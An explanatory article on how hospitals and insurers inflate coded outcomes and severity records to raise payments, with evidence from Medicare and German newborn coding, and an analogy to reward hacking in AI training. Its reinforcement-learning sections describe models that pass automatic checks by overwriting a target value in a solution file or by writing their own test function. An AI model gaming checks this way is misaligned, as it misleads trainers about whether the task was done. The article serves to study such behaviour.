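# Gaming of coded outcome measures in health-care payment, and what it shows about reward hacking by AI agents

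## What does a payer see when it pays for a coded outcome?

In outcome-based payment, a health-care payer (an insurer, a government programme or a regulator) adjusts what it pays a provider according to recorded results, such as infections, readmissions or waiting times. The provider may be a hospital, a clinic, a nursing home or a single doctor. The payer does not observe the care directly. It receives a coded record of a diagnosis, event or time in a standard format, usually written by the provider's own staff. A hospital's infection count can therefore fall because fewer patients caught infections or because staff recorded them differently.

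People who train AI systems have a related problem. They often use an automatic check to score a system's output, and the system can learn to pass the check without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### From a hospital stay to a payment

Much of the evidence on coded payment comes from Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, which is run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Since 1983 Medicare has paid hospitals a fixed price for each stay. The price depends on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category that software assigns from the coded record.

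*Upcoding in medicare* (Joiner, Lin and Pantano, 2024) describes how a hospital stay is coded. When the patient leaves, a doctor writes a discharge summary with the diagnoses, the procedures and an account of the stay. A medical coder, who normally doesn't meet the patient, turns the summary into codes. The main diagnosis or procedure determines the stay's base group, and further diagnoses can move the stay into a more expensive version of that group. The diabetes group, for instance, has three versions: with a major complication or accompanying illness, with a lesser one, and with neither.

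Each group has a weight that reflects how costly such patients usually are, and Medicare multiplies the weight by a base rate. According to *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, the operating base rate for fiscal year 2026 is $6,753. Medicare would pay about $10,130 for a stay with a weight of 1.5, before adjustments for local wages and other factors. A claim can list one principal diagnosis and up to 24 secondary ones, and adding a single diagnosis can change the payment by moving the stay into another of the system's 772 groups.

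The American coding rules in force since October 2026 are the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), from CMS and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). Under these rules, a provider's statement that the patient has a condition is enough to assign the code, and the coder does not test the statement against clinical criteria. A payer that receives a properly assigned code for malnutrition, for example, knows that a clinician wrote "malnutrition" but not what the clinician saw.

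Payers also use diagnoses for risk adjustment, which raises payments or corrects outcome scores for patients recorded as sicker. The largest case is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people on Medicare for a monthly sum. That sum is a base rate multiplied by a risk score based on age, sex, diagnoses and a few other traits. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024) puts enrolment at 55 percent of eligible people in 2025 and payments at $494 billion in 2024. Without the adjustment, insurers would profit most by enrolling healthy people. Outcome scores need a similar correction because a hospital that takes the sickest heart patients will have more deaths, however good its surgeons are. An additional diagnosis can therefore bring an insurer more money and make a hospital's death rate look better than expected.

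Besides paying a price per stay, Medicare penalizes hospitals for poor outcomes. It can cut a hospital's base payments by up to 3 percent for excess readmissions. The quarter of hospitals with the worst record on hospital-acquired conditions lose 1 percent of their Medicare payments. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) leaves that rule unchanged for the coming year. CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Conditions* describes an older rule that applies to the DRG payment itself. Since October 2008, a hospital has received no extra payment for certain largely preventable conditions unless the patient already had them on arrival. The list has 14 categories, including urinary infections from catheters.

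Under the 2008 rule, payment for the listed conditions depends on a letter the hospital enters next to each diagnosis to show whether the condition was present on admission. According to CMS's *Coding*, "Y" (present) and "W" (the clinician cannot tell) allow the higher price, while "N" (not present) and "U" (inadequate documentation) do not.

### How a recorded outcome can improve

Better care is what the payer wants to buy. Nurses take catheters out sooner, fewer patients fall ill, and the count drops.

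A change in recording can produce the same drop without dishonesty. If a hospital starts testing patients for urinary infection on admission, it will find infections that it would previously have noticed on the third day and counted as acquired in the hospital. Its count of ward infections falls, and the new record is more accurate than the old one. Similarly, when doctors start recording a kidney disease that they had always treated, they lawfully and truthfully make their patients look sicker on paper.

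Upcoding, by contrast, means entering a code that pays more than the patient's true condition justifies. Joiner and colleagues list the forms that auditors look for in hospital claims: a base group with too high a weight, a complication that the patient did not have or the chart does not support, a condition falsely marked as present on admission, and separate bills for services that belong under one price. Upcoding on purpose is fraud, but if it was a mistake, Medicare takes back the overpayment. Fraud and mistakes look alike on the claim, and either way the errors tend to be in the provider's financial favor. Berenson and Rice (2015), in *Beyond Measurement and Reward*, observe that providers are more likely to report a step of care when they are paid for it, and less likely to report an adverse event that costs them money.

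Inflation here means the part of a change in the recorded measure that matches no change in the thing measured, whatever the motive. If recorded severity rises by 5 percent because doctors start documenting conditions their patients already had, the whole increase is inflation, even though no one has upcoded.

A provider can also improve its measured outcomes by changing which patients it treats. A surgical unit that turns away frail people will have fewer complications, and its records may still be entirely accurate. *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, by Bastani, Goh and Bayati, cites KC and Terwiesch's finding that specialised hospitals pick patients who are easy to treat. Payers use risk adjustment to make such choices unprofitable. But risk adjustment relies on coded diagnoses, so it gives providers and insurers another reason to code more.

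The effects of selection and coding are hard to separate in spending totals. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14 percent) more on people in private plans in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in the traditional programme. The commission says that favourable selection and more intensive coding both make the risk-adjusted rates too high, but that the available data are often insufficient to separate the factors involved.

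### Two hospitals with the same file

Suppose that over one year, 40 patients at Hospital A catch a urinary infection from a catheter on its wards, and nobody arrives with one. The hospital records 25 of the infections as acquired there and 15 as present on admission. At Hospital B, 25 patients catch the infection on the wards, 15 others arrive with it, and the coders record every case correctly.

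| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| True ward infections | 40 | 25 |
| True infections on arrival | 0 | 15 |
| Recorded as acquired on the ward | 25 | 25 |
| Recorded as present on admission | 15 | 15 |

The payer receives only the lower two rows, so nothing in its file shows that Hospital A has 60 percent more ward infections than Hospital B. Suppose also that the infection raises a stay's weight from 1.0 to 1.5, and that the patient has no other diagnosis that would do so. At the 2026 base rate, each "Y" is worth about $3,380, and the 15 together about $50,600. Hospital B earns that sum by treating people who were already ill when they arrived, while Hospital A earns it on infections for which the 2008 rule was meant to deny extra payment.

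The staff at Hospital A may not have lied. The coding guidelines count a condition as present on admission if it existed when the doctor ordered the admission, and this includes an infection that began in the emergency department. They set no deadline for documenting the condition, and they leave unclear cases to the clinician's judgement. A positive culture on day three is consistent with an infection that began either before or after the admission order. Bastani and colleagues, who looked for signs of such relabelling in real Medicare claims, say that poor training of coders, weak detection of infections or deliberate manipulation could explain it.

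Their model of reporting also includes ward infections that the hospital leaves off the claim. Omission is harder to spot than relabelling. When a hospital relabels infections, its count of infections on arrival goes up, and an analyst may question the sudden rise. Omitting them causes no such rise.

Suppose Hospital A's recorded ward infections fall from 25 to 15 the next year, while the other count stays at 15. Better catheter care may have prevented ten infections. Staff may have stopped testing mild cases, leaving ten infections uncoded. Or the hospital may have admitted ten robust patients in place of ten frail ones who would have been infected. The recorded counts are the same in all three cases, so a scheme that pays on those counts pays the same amount.

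To tell these histories apart, the payer needs information from outside the file. It can audit a chosen part of the records to check them more accurately. For hospital claims, a trained reviewer typically reads the patient's chart. This is slow and expensive, and because the hospital also wrote the chart, the reviewer can catch a code that contradicts the notes more easily than an infection that nobody noted. The payer can also use a record that the provider does not write, such as a record of deaths or a household survey.

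### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it tries and adjusting it towards whatever scored well. When the program is a language model, researchers call it the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Given a prompt, such as a programming problem, the policy produces a batch of responses, and an automatic check scores each one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the process repeats with the updated policy.

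In the programming experiments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the AI model being trained writes 16 responses to each problem. Code that passes the check earns 3.5 points, and code that compiles but fails earns 0.5. If four responses pass and twelve fail, the average is 1.25. In the simplest version of the method, training adjusts the likelihood of each response according to its score's distance from that average, so the four passes (2.25 above) become more likely and the twelve failures (0.75 below) become less likely. Training uses only the scores, so it makes the four passes more likely even if all of them are fakes.

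Fakes of this kind occur in both test settings that Li and colleagues use. In one, the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, and it learns to overwrite the target in its solution file with a value it can reach. In the other, it writes its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the grader executes that version.

Reward hacking, then, is earning reward from a check while failing the task that the check was meant to measure. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put it in a form that fits the two hospitals closely. They call a response a hack if the check accepts it although it is wrong. Let p be the probability that the check accepts a response, p_G the probability of a correct response and p_H the probability of a hack. If the check accepts every correct response, as they assume, then

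p = p_G + p_H

and training with a pass-or-fail reward pushes up p, however it divides. To take invented numbers again, suppose that p rises from 0.50 to 0.70 while p_G falls from 0.45 to 0.30. Hacks have gone from 0.05 to 0.40. The trainer sees a healthy rise in reward while the model gets worse at the task, and Moya and colleagues prove that no amount of further results from the same check would reveal it.

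A better check would reveal it. Li and colleagues distinguish a weak check, which takes little compute and gives the training reward, from a strong check, such as the full set of tests for a problem. The strong check shows whether the model did the task but takes too much compute to run on every response.

### Matching the two settings

| Health-care payment | Training an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Payer | Trainer |
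| Provider, or private insurer | Policy |
| The patient's true condition or outcome | Whether the response does the task |
| Coded record | Result of the weak check |
| Payment or penalty | Reward |
| Chart review in an audit | Strong check |
| Ward infection coded as present on admission | Wrong response that passes the weak check |

Researchers have begun to connect the two literatures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes reward hacking using economists' principal-agent model, in which a principal wants something done but can't fully observe the agent doing it. Bastani and colleagues use the same model for Medicare, as the principal, and its hospitals, as the agents. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) covers both the formal theory of reward hacking and the gap between true clinical complexity and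 the billed group.

The match is inexact in places. The table has no row for fuller and accurate coding, because the nearest counterpart is a correct response that the check used to reject, which Moya and colleagues assume never occurs. It also has no row for the choice of patients, because the trainer picks the prompts in the experiments described here.

Health care can supply remedies with a long record of use, and AI training experiments can test similar remedies where the truth is available. Medicare has paid by DRG for more than forty years and has tried audits, repayments, penalties and rewritten measures on some 3,000 hospitals, mostly without knowing the true rate of what it was paying for. In a training experiment, that rate can be known. Li and colleagues used the strong check to label every response in training, purely for measurement, which no payer could afford to do with every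 chart. It is an open question which remedies carry over, because hospital managers can read a new rule, hire a consultant and worry about prosecution, whereas a policy in training changes only through the scores it receives.

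## How much did severity codes rise when payment depended on them?

Severity codes are used to calculate outcome scores as well as prices, so a change in coding can look like better care. Suppose eight patients die at a hospital in one year, and eight deaths were expected based on the recorded diagnoses of all its patients. The next year, its doctors document more illnesses, which raises the expected number to ten. Eight patients die again, and the hospital now looks 20 percent better than expected, although it treated the same kind of patients. How much payment changes severity codes therefore matters for every adjusted outcome that a payer rewards.

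A rise in recorded severity may simply mean that patients are sicker, so economists have looked for cases in which the payment for a code changed, or differed between providers, while the patients stayed much the same.

### A higher price for complications

In 1988 Medicare gave hospitals a new reason to record complications. About 40 percent of its payment groups (DRGs) came in pairs, one higher-paying and one lower-paying. A patient with an irregular heartbeat, for example, went into the higher-paying group if they had a complication or were at least 70. Analysis suggested that patients without complications cost about the same at any age, so Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that prices rose by an average of 11 percent for the higher-paying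 groups and fell by an average of 6 percent for the lower-paying ones. For a pair that had paid $5,000 and $4,000 (invented figures), this would raise the value of a recorded complication from $1,000 to $1,790.

The reform suits a study of coding because it changed prices but not the patients, and changed prices more in some pairs than in others. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, compared the pairs using a fifth of all Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals shifted patients into the higher-paying group most where the price gap had widened most, and collected an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. General improvements in record-keeping, or an ageing population, would have affected pairs with large and small price changes alike.

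Care changed much less than coding. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses, kept them longer, operated on them more often or prevented more deaths among them. The hospitals spent the extra money on patients with all diagnoses, not just the better-paid ones.

Some of the added codes probably describe real illnesses that doctors had always treated. Before 1988, age alone put a 75-year-old in the higher-paying group, so a hospital earned nothing extra by recording that patient's complication. After that, recording it raised the payment. The extra payment reflects coding inflation even where the codes were accurate.

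### Pneumonia and hospital ownership

For-profit hospitals reacted especially strongly to the 1988 prices, and pneumonia claims show a similar difference by ownership. *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, by Silverman and Skinner (published in a journal in 2004 as *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership*), tracked the share of pneumonia and respiratory infection cases in the most expensive DRG, which paid about $2,000 more. Between 1989 and 1996 that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit status.

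A company that buys a hospital may also change which patients the hospital attracts, so part of the 37 points could reflect sicker patients, but probably not most of it. After 1996 the index of upcoding fell significantly in response to bad publicity and lawsuits, which could not have changed how ill patients were. Non-profit hospitals in heavily for-profit areas were almost as likely to upcode as their for-profit neighbours, which suggests that local competition or habit mattered as well as ownership. The fall after 1996 is a poor measure of how many codes had been false, because a hospital that fears prosecution may also drop codes it could have justified.

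### Birth weights just below the payment line

Germany began to pay hospitals by diagnosis-related group (DRG) in 2003. A newborn's group depends partly on birth weight, with thresholds at 600, 750, 875, 1,000, 1,250, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 grams. In 2010 hospitals received an average of €13,848 for a baby between 1,500 and 1,999 grams and €27,205 for a baby between 1,250 and 1,499 grams. Recording a birth weight of 1,490 grams instead of 1,510 therefore raised the average payment by about €13,400 for a child who needed nearly the same care.

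Jürges and Köberlein (2013), in *First Do No Harm. Then Do Not Cheat*, used official statistics on about 10 million births from 1996 to 2010. Until 2003 hospitals received a daily rate for newborns, so birth-weight thresholds did not affect their income. Afterwards, recorded weights moved from just above the thresholds to just below them. They estimate that hospitals put at least 12,000 infants into a lighter class over the first eight years and gained nearly €115 million, or about €9,600 per child. The 12,000 figure is equal to roughly 3 percent of the babies born under 2,500 grams in those years.

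Few innocent explanations fit this pattern. Rounding fits poorly because staff also rounded weights before 2003, and rounding 1,510 grams down to 1,500 leaves a baby in the lower-paid class. Better medicine does not explain it either, because it lets more very light babies be born alive but does not move babies' weights from just above a payment threshold to just below it. Fuller coding might account for many of the complications in Dafny's data, but it cannot explain the weights, because German hospitals already weighed babies before 2003. The birth weights are therefore much stronger evidence of false records than the complications are.

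Some of the false birth weights may be real measurements taken late. Newborns lose about 5 percent of their weight in the first few days, so a baby born at 1,560 grams can weigh less than 1,500 soon afterwards. This weight loss also makes the records practically impossible to check later. Economists have since used the birth-weight case in laboratory experiments to test audits and fines. The pattern extends beyond Germany to Japan, where a lower weight lets a hospital bill for more days of intensive care. Shigeoka and Fushimi, whom Jürges and Köberlein cite, found manipulated weights there at 1,000 and 1,500 grams.

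### The most severe category, 2011 to 2019

Later American evidence covers many more diagnoses but doesn't come from a sudden price change. Daniel Crespin and colleagues at RAND examined stays for 239 conditions in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin, which together account for nearly a fifth of the country's hospital discharges. Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue?* reports the results, published in *Health Affairs*. The number of discharges in the highest severity category rose by 41 percent from 2011 to 2019. The researchers would have expected a 13 percent rise from changes in the hospitals and in their patients' demographics, existing illnesses and length of stay.

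By this estimate, changed coding accounts for about two thirds of the increase. It added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019, including $5.8 billion from private health plans and $4.6 billion from Medicare. Heart failure and shock contributed the most cases.

The result depends on how well the 13 percent captures real illness, and it could be wrong in either direction. If hospitals began treating milder cases without admitting them, the patients they did admit would be sicker in ways the records don't show, and the method would attribute that extra illness to coding. But the researchers also know patients' existing illnesses only from codes, so if hospitals had begun to document more of them, the method would mistake some of the change in coding for a change in health. Crespin's team leaves open how much of the increase was fraud and how much was more complete and accurate coding.

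### How Geruso and Layton separate coding from selection

In Medicare Advantage, the insurer gains from an added diagnosis. In an example from MedPAC, Medicare paid an insurer $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, or $11,630 if the insurer also reported vascular disease. Doctors in traditional Medicare mostly earn a fee for each procedure, so an added diagnosis seldom raises their pay.

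Insurers can add diagnoses by paying doctors according to their patients' risk scores, sending a nurse to a member's home for an assessment, or searching medical charts for conditions that the doctor's bill left out. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity*, from the health-policy research group KFF, finds that chart reviews increase the payment for one in six members.

Comparing risk scores in private plans with those in traditional Medicare gives a misleading measure of the effect, because healthier people tend to choose private plans. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, avoid this problem by averaging risk scores over everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever programme they have chosen.

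In an invented county of 100 people, 50 are healthy, with a score of 0.8, and 50 are frail, with a score of 1.2, so the county's average is 1.0. Now 20 of the healthy people join a private plan. If the plan codes just as traditional Medicare does, its members average 0.8 and the 80 people still in traditional Medicare average 1.05, but the county's average stays at 1.0 because no one's score has changed. If the plan instead adds 0.064 to each member's score, the county's average rises to 1.0128. The plan's average is still only 0.864, far below 1.05, so someone who compared the two programmes directly would see no sign of extra coding.

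In symbols, let r̂ be the average score that the county would have if everyone were in traditional Medicare, θ the share of people in private plans, and ρ the amount that private coding adds to a person's score. The county's average is then

r̄ = r̂ + ρθ

and its slope, the change in r̄ for each unit of change in θ, is ρ. Selection affects who is in which programme but not r̂. If the added amount differs from person to person, the slope gives the average for those who switched.

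Geruso and Layton needed large changes in θ to estimate the slope. Medicare's drug benefit, which began in 2006, produced them because insurers could sell it together with a private plan. The share of people in private plans doubled between 2005 and 2011, rising much more in some counties than in others. The two economists followed 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011 and controlled for lasting differences between counties and changes common to the whole country.

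Medicare bases risk scores on the previous year's diagnoses, so a person who switches to a private plan in January keeps a score from traditional Medicare for the whole first year. Any extra coding by private plans should therefore affect scores a year late, and it did. An increase of 10 percentage points in private enrolment had no visible effect on a county's average score in the same year but raised it by 0.64 points in the next. Private plans thus gave people scores 6.4 percent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare, and the difference reached 8.7 percent by the second year. A 6.4 percent increase caused by a real decline in health would be equivalent to 39 percent of the population becoming diabetic.

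The estimate would still be wrong if people's health happened to decline wherever private enrolment had just grown. Geruso and Layton checked for this using deaths among people aged 65 and over and new cancers in the counties with an independent registry, neither of which insurers record. They also checked the part of the risk score that depends only on age and sex. None of these measures changed with private enrolment.

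A separate test in Massachusetts compared 10,337 people who joined a private plan around their 65th birthday with 34,901 who chose traditional Medicare and bought supplementary cover. The difference between the two groups' scores was stable for three years before that birthday. Afterwards, the private group's scores grew by 4.7 to 5.8 percent more. Members of private plans also became more likely to see a doctor at least once in any six months, so some of their extra diagnoses came from extra visits and may well have been correct.

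Risk scores were about 16 percent higher than under traditional Medicare in private plans owned by doctors or hospitals, and about 6 percent higher in other private plans. Doctors record the diagnoses and insurers receive the payments, so common ownership probably makes it easier to get the codes recorded, although other differences between the two kinds of plan can't be ruled out as the cause. At the average increase of 6.4 percent, the estimated extra cost to Medicare in 2014 was $10.2 billion, or $2.4 billion after Medicare's across-the-board cut to private-plan scores.

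### Prescriptions and deaths as second records

Two other methods compare the codes with outside information. Jacobs and Kronick (2018), whose results MedPAC reports, used prescriptions, because taking insulin or heart medicine indicates something about a patient's health regardless of which diagnoses the insurer submits. Holding health constant in this way, they found that risk scores in private plans grew about 1 percent a year faster than in traditional Medicare from 2008 to 2015. Over seven years that adds up to a gap of about 7 percent, on top of any gap that existed in 2008. The method would overstate the effect of coding if private plans treat the same illness with fewer drugs, because their patients would then look healthier than they are.

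Curto and colleagues (2025), in *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage*, used death rates to estimate how much plans inflated their risk scores. If the members of two plans die at the same rate but one plan reports much higher risk scores, coding is a likely reason. In data from 2014, their average estimate of inflation was 8.4 percent. This method is also imperfect, because a plan that keeps sick members alive longer would seem to exaggerate their illness, and arthritis raises costs but causes few deaths.

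The estimates vary widely around the average. They range from 3.4 to 12.7 percent among the eight largest insurers and from 1.1 to 22.2 percent among the 20 largest contracts. Some plans hardly inflate their scores, so the incentive alone does not determine how a company behaves.

The three methods agree fairly well for the years up to 2015, and estimates for later years are higher. MedPAC cites work by Kronick and colleagues that estimates the gap at 10.1 percent in 2016 and 17.4 percent in 2021. It also cites a study by Jacobs and Layton of people who switched programmes, which gives 18.6 percent for 2021. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimates the resulting revenue for 697 contracts held by 193 insurers. Becker's reports that paper's total for 2021 as $33 billion in *Medicare Advantage coding differences drove $33B in extra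 payments*.

### What MedPAC and the insurers disagree about

MedPAC projects that risk scores in private plans will be about 10 percent higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The law requires Medicare to cut private-plan scores by at least 5.9 percent, which leaves them about 4 percent too high. That excess accounts for $22 billion of the $76 billion in higher payments. Favourable selection accounts for most of the rest.

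To reach the 10 percent, MedPAC compares people who match on age, sex, whether they live in an institution, and whether they qualify for Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. It assumes that matched groups are equally ill in both programmes and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. A poster MedPAC (2026) presented in June lists this assumption among the method's limitations. If private plans attracted people who were sicker than these traits suggest, the method would count their extra illness as coding. But Geruso and Layton found that private plans attract healthier people, and the recent studies that use other data or methods give slightly larger estimates than MedPAC's.

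The insurers' side cites a much smaller number. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the lobby group Better Medicare Alliance, contrasts MedPAC's 10 percent with an estimate of 1.5 to 2 percent by officials at CMS. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, explain that the officials, Albanese and colleagues, recalculated the scores from 2022 data with a new risk model, which drops about 2,000 diagnosis codes that insurers could easily exploit. The officials assumed that insurers would not change their coding in response, and they subtracted the cut that the law requires.

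So the memo compares a figure from before the cut with one from after it. MedPAC's matching figure for 2026 is 4 percent. For 2024, the latest year with data, MedPAC estimates a gap of about 9 percent under the new model and 18 percent under the old one. The cut required by law would reduce the 9 percent to between 2 and 3. Both sides find that the new model roughly halves the gap, and they differ by one or two percentage points on what remains, rather than eight. Adler and colleagues expect the officials' figure to be too optimistic, because insurers will probably adapt to the new list of codes.

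The critics' stronger argument is that MedPAC's numbers are uncertain. In March 2025 the commission projected a coding gap of 16 percent for that year. A year later it lowered the figure to 12 percent, mainly because new data showed a larger effect of the new model and slower growth in coding. *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare*, from the insurers' trade association AHIP, also points out that CMS studies coding differences every year and has judged the minimum cut sufficient. The Congressional Budget Office projects an excess of 5 to 10 percent in total payments, which include selection as well as coding, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). MedPAC's comparable figure is 14 percent.

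Part of the dispute is over what to measure, not how to calculate it. Better Medicare Alliance (2026) objects that MedPAC leaves out the benefits of private plans. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry*, MedPAC examines what private plans cost Medicare, while its critics want to discuss the plans' value. A plan can cost more and be worth more to its members, but that would not make its recorded diagnoses comparable with those recorded elsewhere.

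### Fuller coding and false coding

Traditional Medicare's records may be less accurate than those of private plans that look harder for diagnoses. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little financial reason to list every condition, and MedPAC accepts that they may leave some out. But Medicare can overpay private plans even when their coding is truthful, because it sets the payment for each diagnosis using traditional Medicare's records.

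Medicare can overpay a private plan even when every diagnosis is true. In an invented example, 20 of 100 people have diabetes, and care costs $10,000 a year for each of them and $7,000 for everyone else. Doctors in traditional Medicare record only 10 of the 20 cases. The 10 people with the code cost $10,000 each, while the 90 without it cost $7,333 on average because 10 of them have unrecorded diabetes. Medicare therefore pays a base of $7,333 per person and adds $2,667 for the code. If a private plan enrols the same 100 people and correctly records all 20 cases, it receives $786,667 for care that costs $760,000, an overpayment of 3.5 percent.

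Laboratory tests and medical records show more directly how ill people are. According to MedPAC, Oseran and colleagues (2025) used both and found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, once they allowed for age and sex. Diabetes was more common in private plans. Kronick and colleagues, however, found that private plans reported obesity 96 percent more often, and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often. Such large differences in coding, when illness rates are similar, are strong evidence of inflation, but they don't show which records are wrong. Private plans may report obesity in people who are not obese, or doctors in traditional Medicare may fail to record it in people who are.

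*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* ranks private contracts by how many diagnoses people gain after switching from traditional Medicare, compared with people who join other contracts in the same area. Members of the contracts that added the most diagnoses were less likely to receive the procedures and prescriptions that fit their diagnoses. Some of those diagnoses may have been recorded only to raise the payment, but a plan that searches harder for diagnoses also finds milder cases, which need less treatment.

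Jürges and Köberlein describe swapping the main and secondary diagnoses as semi-legal, placing it between fuller coding and false coding. An auditor who reads the chart can in principle detect such swaps, as well as coded illnesses that the chart does not mention. For example, federal audits found almost $180 million in overpayments to two plans over two years, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, September 2026). A falsified chart is much harder to detect, because the code matches the false entry.

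Claims statistics seldom show what the person who entered a wrong code believed. The German data come closest, because hospital records also describe the newborns' health. Hospitals were more likely to record a low weight when the baby was in poor health for its weight and would probably cost more to treat. Staff who cared only about revenue would have understated the weight of any baby just above a payment threshold. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that doctors and midwives find it easier to cheat when the higher fee matches the care that the child will need. If so, they knew that the weights were false but thought the payment fair. The data on complications, pneumonia and risk scores include no comparable evidence of motive, so they can be used to estimate inflation but not how much of it was intentional.

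## How much of the improvement in paid outcomes was real?

Providers can change an outcome score indirectly, through severity codes, or directly, by changing the record of the outcome itself. To find out how much of a recorded improvement is real, researchers need either a second record of the same outcome, kept by people with less to gain from it, or a comparison group whose records should have changed in the same way.

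### Infections that Medicare stopped paying for

Hospitals billed for fewer catheter infections almost as soon as Medicare's 2008 rule on hospital-acquired conditions took effect. *Impact of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Hospital-Acquired Conditions Policy* (Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues, 2015) tracked claims from 569 hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York. When the policy began, the odds that a claim listed an infection from a blood-vessel catheter dropped by 25 percent, and the odds that it listed a urinary infection from a bladder catheter dropped by 13 percent. After that, the rates levelled off or drifted slightly down.

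Berenson and Rice report a larger drop, citing *Tension Between Quality Measurement, Public Quality Reporting, and Pay for Performance* (Farmer, Black and Bonow, 2013). They write that the recording of some unpaid events, such as objects left in the body after surgery and bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters in large veins), fell by 50 percent in a single quarter, while other clinical data showed no reduction. For infections, the drop that Kawai and colleagues measured is a better estimate because it accounts for the trend before the policy.

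The second record comes from the National Healthcare Safety Network, a surveillance system run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Hospitals' infection-control staff report cases to it using standard clinical definitions, separately from the bills. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) used these counts from 398 hospitals or health systems and found no change when the policy began. After the policy, central-line infections occurred at 1.00 times the rate expected from the earlier trend, and urinary infections at 1.03 times. Pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the policy did not cover, followed much the same course.

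Before 2008, surveillance counts of infections were falling while the odds of a billed infection were rising by 17 percent a quarter for blood-vessel catheters and 19 percent for bladder catheters. Billing codes were a poor measure of infections even before Medicare attached a penalty to them, so the sudden drop in billed infections in 2008 is weak evidence of how actual infection rates changed.

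Most of the infections that hospitals coded were still exempt from the rule because hospitals marked them as present on admission. *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Hospital-Acquired Conditions Policy* (Calderwood, Kawai and colleagues, 2018) examined 65 million Medicare stays at 3,291 hospitals from 2007 to 2011. After the policy began, hospitals marked 82 percent of central-line infections and 91 percent of urinary infections this way. These shares do not prove false coding, because many patients arrive from nursing homes with a catheter already in place, and hospitals had only just begun to record which conditions were present on admission. But Calderwood concluded that the policy "mostly led to changes in coding practices", according to PSQH's *Study: CMS Penalties for Hospital-Acquired Conditions Have Little Impact*.

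Hospitals had little money at stake. A stay with a listed infection often has another complication that puts it in the same expensive payment group, so removing the infection from the calculation doesn't change the payment. Calderwood and colleagues found that, when hospitals coded an infection as acquired on the ward, the rule affected payment for only 0.4 percent of stays with a central-line infection and 5.7 percent of those with a urinary infection. In *Medicare's Policy Not to Pay for Treating Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (2009), McNair, Luft and Bindman had applied the rule to California's 2006 claims and estimated that it would save Medicare about $1.1 million a year nationwide.

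Hospitals had so little to gain that large-scale fraud for these payments seems unlikely. But Medicare also began to publish each hospital's infection rates, which gave hospitals another reason to care about the codes, and few coders would have known in advance which stays the rule would affect.

One study does find signs of better care. *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters, Daniels and colleagues, 2015) used counts that nursing units in 1,381 hospitals reported to a database run by the American Nurses Association. The policy was associated with improvement in central-line and urinary infections, but not in pressure ulcers or falls with injury. Waters and colleagues suggest that hospitals know which routines prevent infections but have less evidence on how to prevent ulcers and falls. According to The Hospitalist (2015), an accompanying editorial attributed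 the difference to how hard the preventive routines are to carry out. A general shift in how nurses reported harm would probably have affected all four measures, so the contrast is some evidence of a real gain. But other campaigns against infections were under way in the same years, and Lee and colleagues saw no change at the time of the policy. A small real effect on infections is possible, but it would not explain a 25 percent drop in bills within one quarter.

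### Ward infections recorded as present on admission

Comparing bills with surveillance counts can show that the two diverged, but not how many hospital-acquired infections hospitals relabelled as present on admission. Two chart reviews gave opposite answers. Bastani and colleagues describe a review of 80 charts at the University of Michigan, which found that coders often listed infections as present on admission although the chart showed that the patient had caught them in hospital. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had reviewers examine a few hundred charts from across the country, and they found very little upcoding. Catheter infections are so rare that samples of this size contain few of them.

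Bastani and colleagues instead compared states. Twenty-six states required hospitals to report adverse events before 2008, but some asked for much more detail than others. The researchers classed a state as strict if it required at least two of three items: the patient's record or billing number, a detailed description of the event, and its cause. Eight states qualified: Connecticut, Florida, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island and South Dakota. A hospital in these states would find it harder to hide a ward infection, because officials could trace the case to a chart and sometimes inspect the hospital.

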